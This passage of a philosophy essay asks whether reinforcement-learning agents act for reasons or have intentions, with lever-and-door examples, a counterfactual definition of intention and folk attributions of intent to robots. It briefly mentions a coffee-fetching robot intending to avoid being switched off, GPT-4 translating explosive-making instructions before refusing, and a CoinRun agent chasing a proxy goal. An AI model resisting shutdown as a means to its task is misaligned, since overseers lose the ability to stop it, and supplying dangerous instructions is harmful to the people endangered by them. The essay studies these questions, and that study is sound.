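A model-based agent at the same lever could represent that pressing it opens the door and that the reward is behind the door, and could choose to press by working through these steps. If the reward disappeared from its model, it would stop pressing without needing another trial. Butlin argues that agents that search ahead like this act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and choose the action on that basis. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a similar condition for agency in general, holding that an agent is essentially something that can model what would happen if it acted in different ways. By that condition, the Q-learning agent would not be an agent at all.

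Dung objects that Butlin has described only goal-directed control. When a person reaches for a cup, parts of the brain predict the results of possible arm movements and use the predictions to select one. The person can't reflect on these calculations, and we wouldn't call them the person's reasons. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it can combine its beliefs flexibly, revise them in light of evidence, and reflect on its reasons and approve or reject them. He leaves open whether a simpler system could qualify in some other way. That caution is sensible, because a toddler who drags a chair to the cupboard to reach the biscuits seems to have a reason for doing so, even though she is far too young to assess it.

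The planning Sokoban agent falls somewhere in between, since nobody gave it a model but it plans routes for the boxes before pushing them. When researchers altered a stored route, the agent usually followed the altered version, so the route works like the shopper's list. If the route had only predicted the agent's moves, like the detective's list, altering it would not have changed them.

By Butlin's reasoning, there is a fair case that the Sokoban agent acts for reasons, since it makes a series of pushes partly because they lead to a target. The case is weaker than for a planner that scores several outcomes and picks the best, because the Sokoban agent tends to take the first route it finds between box and target. Nothing found in its network suggests that it can reflect on what it does or why, so it doesn't meet Dung's conditions. It still seems reasonable to say that the agent pushes a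 box along a corridor to get it to a particular target, which we couldn't say of the Q-learning agent and its door.

### Plans that settle a question

On Bratman's account, intending a route requires being committed to it. The Sokoban agent carries its routes over from one move to the next and keeps only one of any competing routes for a box, which is a simple way of keeping plans consistent. But the network recomputes its routes before every move, and it has no separate stage where a box's destination is settled and it considers only how to get the box there.

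*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) argues that Bratman was wrong to separate deliberating about what to do from reasoning about how to do it. On his view, forming an intention ends the first stage and begins the second. In model-based reinforcement learning, planning means simulating what would follow from possible decisions, and the agent can't tell how good an end is without simulating the means. Psychologists see this in tasks where a first choice affects the probability of getting each set of later options. People's first choices depend on how likely each one is to lead to good options, and change when those probabilities or the later rewards change. If this is what planning is, then people select means and ends together, and an intention can't come before planning.

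The argument is convincing about how people weigh up ends, since whether it is worth visiting a sister on Saturday depends partly on the trains. It is less convincing against Bratman's reason for having intentions at all, which is that people have limited time and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Once the woman has decided to go on Saturday, she can tell her sister, buy a ticket and think about something else. A machine with enough time and computing power to simulate everything again before each move doesn't need to settle anything in advance, so it could plan very well without having intentions in Bratman's sense.

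Reinforcement learning does have something closer to a commitment. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* mentions "options", which group many small actions, such as the arm movements for picking up a drink, into a single choice. In the usual version, an agent that has chosen an option follows it until a stopping condition applies. This resembles a decision that a person doesn't reconsider at every step, though the agent may be unable to reconsider it even when something unexpected happens.

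### The door and the bell

None of these accounts provides a procedure for testing an agent at a lever. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) treats an intention as reaching a certain goal, however long that takes, and looks for evidence of it in the agent's policy. But each press of the lever both opens the door and rings the bell, so knowing which situations the agent reliably reaches isn't enough to show which one it intends.

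Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by what the agent would do if the result were certain anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow without water. In general, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be at least as good for the agent were the outcome guaranteed under that action.

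Suppose the reward behind the door is 10 and the reward for pressing the lever is −1. The agent collects the reward whenever the door is open.

| Situation | Total if it presses | Total if it doesn't | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door and bell both depend on the lever | 9 | 0 | Press |
| Door is open anyway | 9 | 10 | Don't press |
| Bell rings anyway | 9 | 0 | Press |

The agent intended to open the door but not to ring the bell. It would have no reason to press if the door were already open, and just as much reason as before if the bell were already ringing.

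The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π̂ that it could have followed. Let Y be a set of outcomes that includes the one in question. The agent intends the outcomes in Y only if

expected total under π ≤ expected total under π̂, with the outcomes in Y fixed as π would have made them

The inequality is true for the door (9 ≤ 10) but false for the bell (9 ≤ 0). It is also true for the door and the bell together, so the definition adds that no smaller part of Y may satisfy the inequality. Since the door satisfies it alone, this condition excludes the bell.

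The test allows sets because people often act for several reasons at once. If the lever instead released two food pellets worth 5 each, pressing would still bring 9. If one pellet were guaranteed, not pressing would bring only 5, so neither pellet passes the test alone. If both were guaranteed, not pressing would bring 10, so the agent intends to release both.

Under this definition, an agent can also cause an outcome intentionally on some occasions and not on others. If the wind blows the door open at the moment the agent presses, the agent doesn't intentionally cause the door to be open that time, because the door would have been open anyway.

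This last feature fixes a fault in a 2018 definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Under that definition, roughly, an agent intends to bring about a result if it acts to influence the matter and the result is the best one possible under its policy. Ward and colleagues test this on a program that recommends videos and gets more reward the longer someone watches. Sometimes the viewer falls asleep with the app running. This is the best possible result for the program, but the program doesn't control it. Under the 2018 definition, the program intends the viewing only when the viewer falls asleep, and not when its choice of video keeps the viewer watching. The new definition reverses both answers. Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes something, its decision is an actual cause of it according to the agent's own model of the world.

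They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to something the agent values. The door is on such a path, unlike the bell. The agent therefore intends the means to an end as well as the end. If a robot has to acquire beans, run the espresso machine and avoid being switched off in order to fetch coffee, it intends all of these things if it succeeds.

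The definition is narrower than some legal ideas of intent. A man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the plane's insurance may not care whether the passengers die. The law can treat their deaths as indirectly intended because they are almost certain to follow, but under the definition he doesn't intend them. Similarly, if the lever also gave someone in the next room an electric shock, the agent wouldn't intend the shock any more than it intends the bell, even if it knew about the shock.

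### Testing the agent from outside

The calculation so far relies on the agent's own picture of the world and on what it values, both of which are hard to read from a network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which uses only behaviour. Researchers fix an outcome, such as the door being open, and see whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this gives the same answers as the subjective definition under two conditions:

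- The agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it would adopt the best possible policy after any such change to its environment.
- It follows its usual policy instead of the alternative only if its usual policy brings strictly more reward.

The condition about strictly higher reward deals with ties. If pressing carried no penalty, an agent facing an open door would get a reward of 10 whether or not it pressed. It might keep pressing, and the behavioural test would miss its intention to open the door.

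Robust optimality is a much more serious restriction, because few one-task agents come close to it. A frozen agent that has only seen the door closed may keep pressing when it finds the door open, just as DQN failed to cross an empty road. This could mean that it never pressed in order to open the door, or that it can't handle a scene it hasn't seen before.

The CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level even with the coin directly in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it didn't intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so by their test it did intend to get the coin. Their conclusion about the first agent is plausible because it still handled the obstacles well. However, a complete test would fix every relevant combination of outcomes, which they admit isn't feasible. The result therefore shows only that getting the coin wasn't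 by itself a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour.

Some systems also pass the behavioural test for intention too easily. A thermostat switches on the heating and wouldn't do so if the room were warm anyway, so by this test it intends to warm the room. A Q-learning agent trained with the door sometimes open and sometimes closed will learn to press the lever only when the door is closed. It then passes the test for intending to open the door, although it has no model of what the lever does. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition may apply to any system that adapts, but they consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely fit the description of a rational agent.

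Changing one outcome can unintentionally change other things. GPT-4, a language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked it to. When the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user how to make explosives. More likely, naming the explosive alerted GPT-4 to the text's subject or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Experiments on game-playing agents carry the same risk, since an open door also changes the picture on the screen.

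### Several kinds of agency

Another approach is to treat intention as part of what a system needs to be an agent. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose three criteria for agency based on Davidson's work. An agent's actions must come from its own beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and be explainable to an observer as effects of those inner states. They apply these criteria to a type of program that stores probabilities for the state of the world separately from its preferences about what it will observe, and uses both to choose actions.

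This separation is an advantage over DQN, whose action values combine what is likely with what is good. But the designers of such a program decide which numbers to call beliefs and which to call preferences, so McDermott's warning about wishful names applies. If the explainability criterion depends on how much an observer can work out, it has the same weakness as the Lovelace test, whose result could change while the program stayed the same.

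Dung describes agency along five dimensions, and doesn't think any single property is enough for it. A system can rank high on one dimension and low on another, so there may be no answer to whether a cat is more of an agent overall than a chess program.

| Dimension | What it concerns | A game-playing agent trained by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many different situations | At least a minimal degree |
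| Autonomy | Acting unprompted and relying on what it has learned | Yes |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without help | Low, because its world is virtual |
| Planning | Treating some results as useful for later ones | At least a minimal degree |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | No clear case so far |

Dung uses "intentionality" to mean the capacity to act for reasons, not aboutness. His scheme clarifies where he and Butlin disagree. They largely agree about what a model-based agent does, but Butlin counts its use of a model as acting for reasons, while Dung counts it as a higher degree of goal-directedness. The scheme doesn't settle which of these should be called intention, and other philosophers are most likely to reject its requirement of reflection.

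### When people say that a machine meant it

Most people don't use any of these theories when they judge that a machine did something on purpose. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. Nearly everyone described the shapes as characters chasing each other, fighting and hiding.

In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (2017), Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke showed 90 people pictures and descriptions of eight behaviours by either a person or a humanoid robot. Participants rated how intentional each behaviour was and how plausible various explanations of it were, and their ratings were largely similar for the robot and the person. *Too good to be true* (2024) describes an experiment by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle in which people read about a robot's or a person's behaviour,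 without seeing either, and gave similar kinds of explanation for both in their own words. *Too good to be true* itself found that people turn down free gifts from robots because they suspect bad intentions.

People talk about organisations in the same way. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants attributed mental states to individual humans, groups and artificial agents to the same degree. When someone says a company knew its product was dangerous, they may want to hold the company responsible without believing that it has a mind. People who say a robot knew what it was doing could be doing the same.

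These judgements also vary with who is judging and what the machine looks like, neither of which affects how it chooses its actions. *Too good to be true* cites a finding that people whose work involves interpreting other minds, such as psychotherapists, attribute intentionality to robots more often than roboticists do. In *Seeing Minds in Others*, participants rated how much of a mind they saw in a series of faces that changed gradually from a machine's to a human's. They rated a humanoid robot no higher than a mechanical-looking one, but gave higher ratings once the face had some human features.

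Dennett's intentional stance treats belief as a matter of successful prediction, so on his view people's descriptions of a machine count as evidence to the extent that they predict what it will do. Even by that standard, a description can fit everything an observer has seen and still be wrong. Anyone who watched the first CoinRun agent during training would have said it was trying to get the coin, and would have predicted its moves correctly until someone moved the coin.
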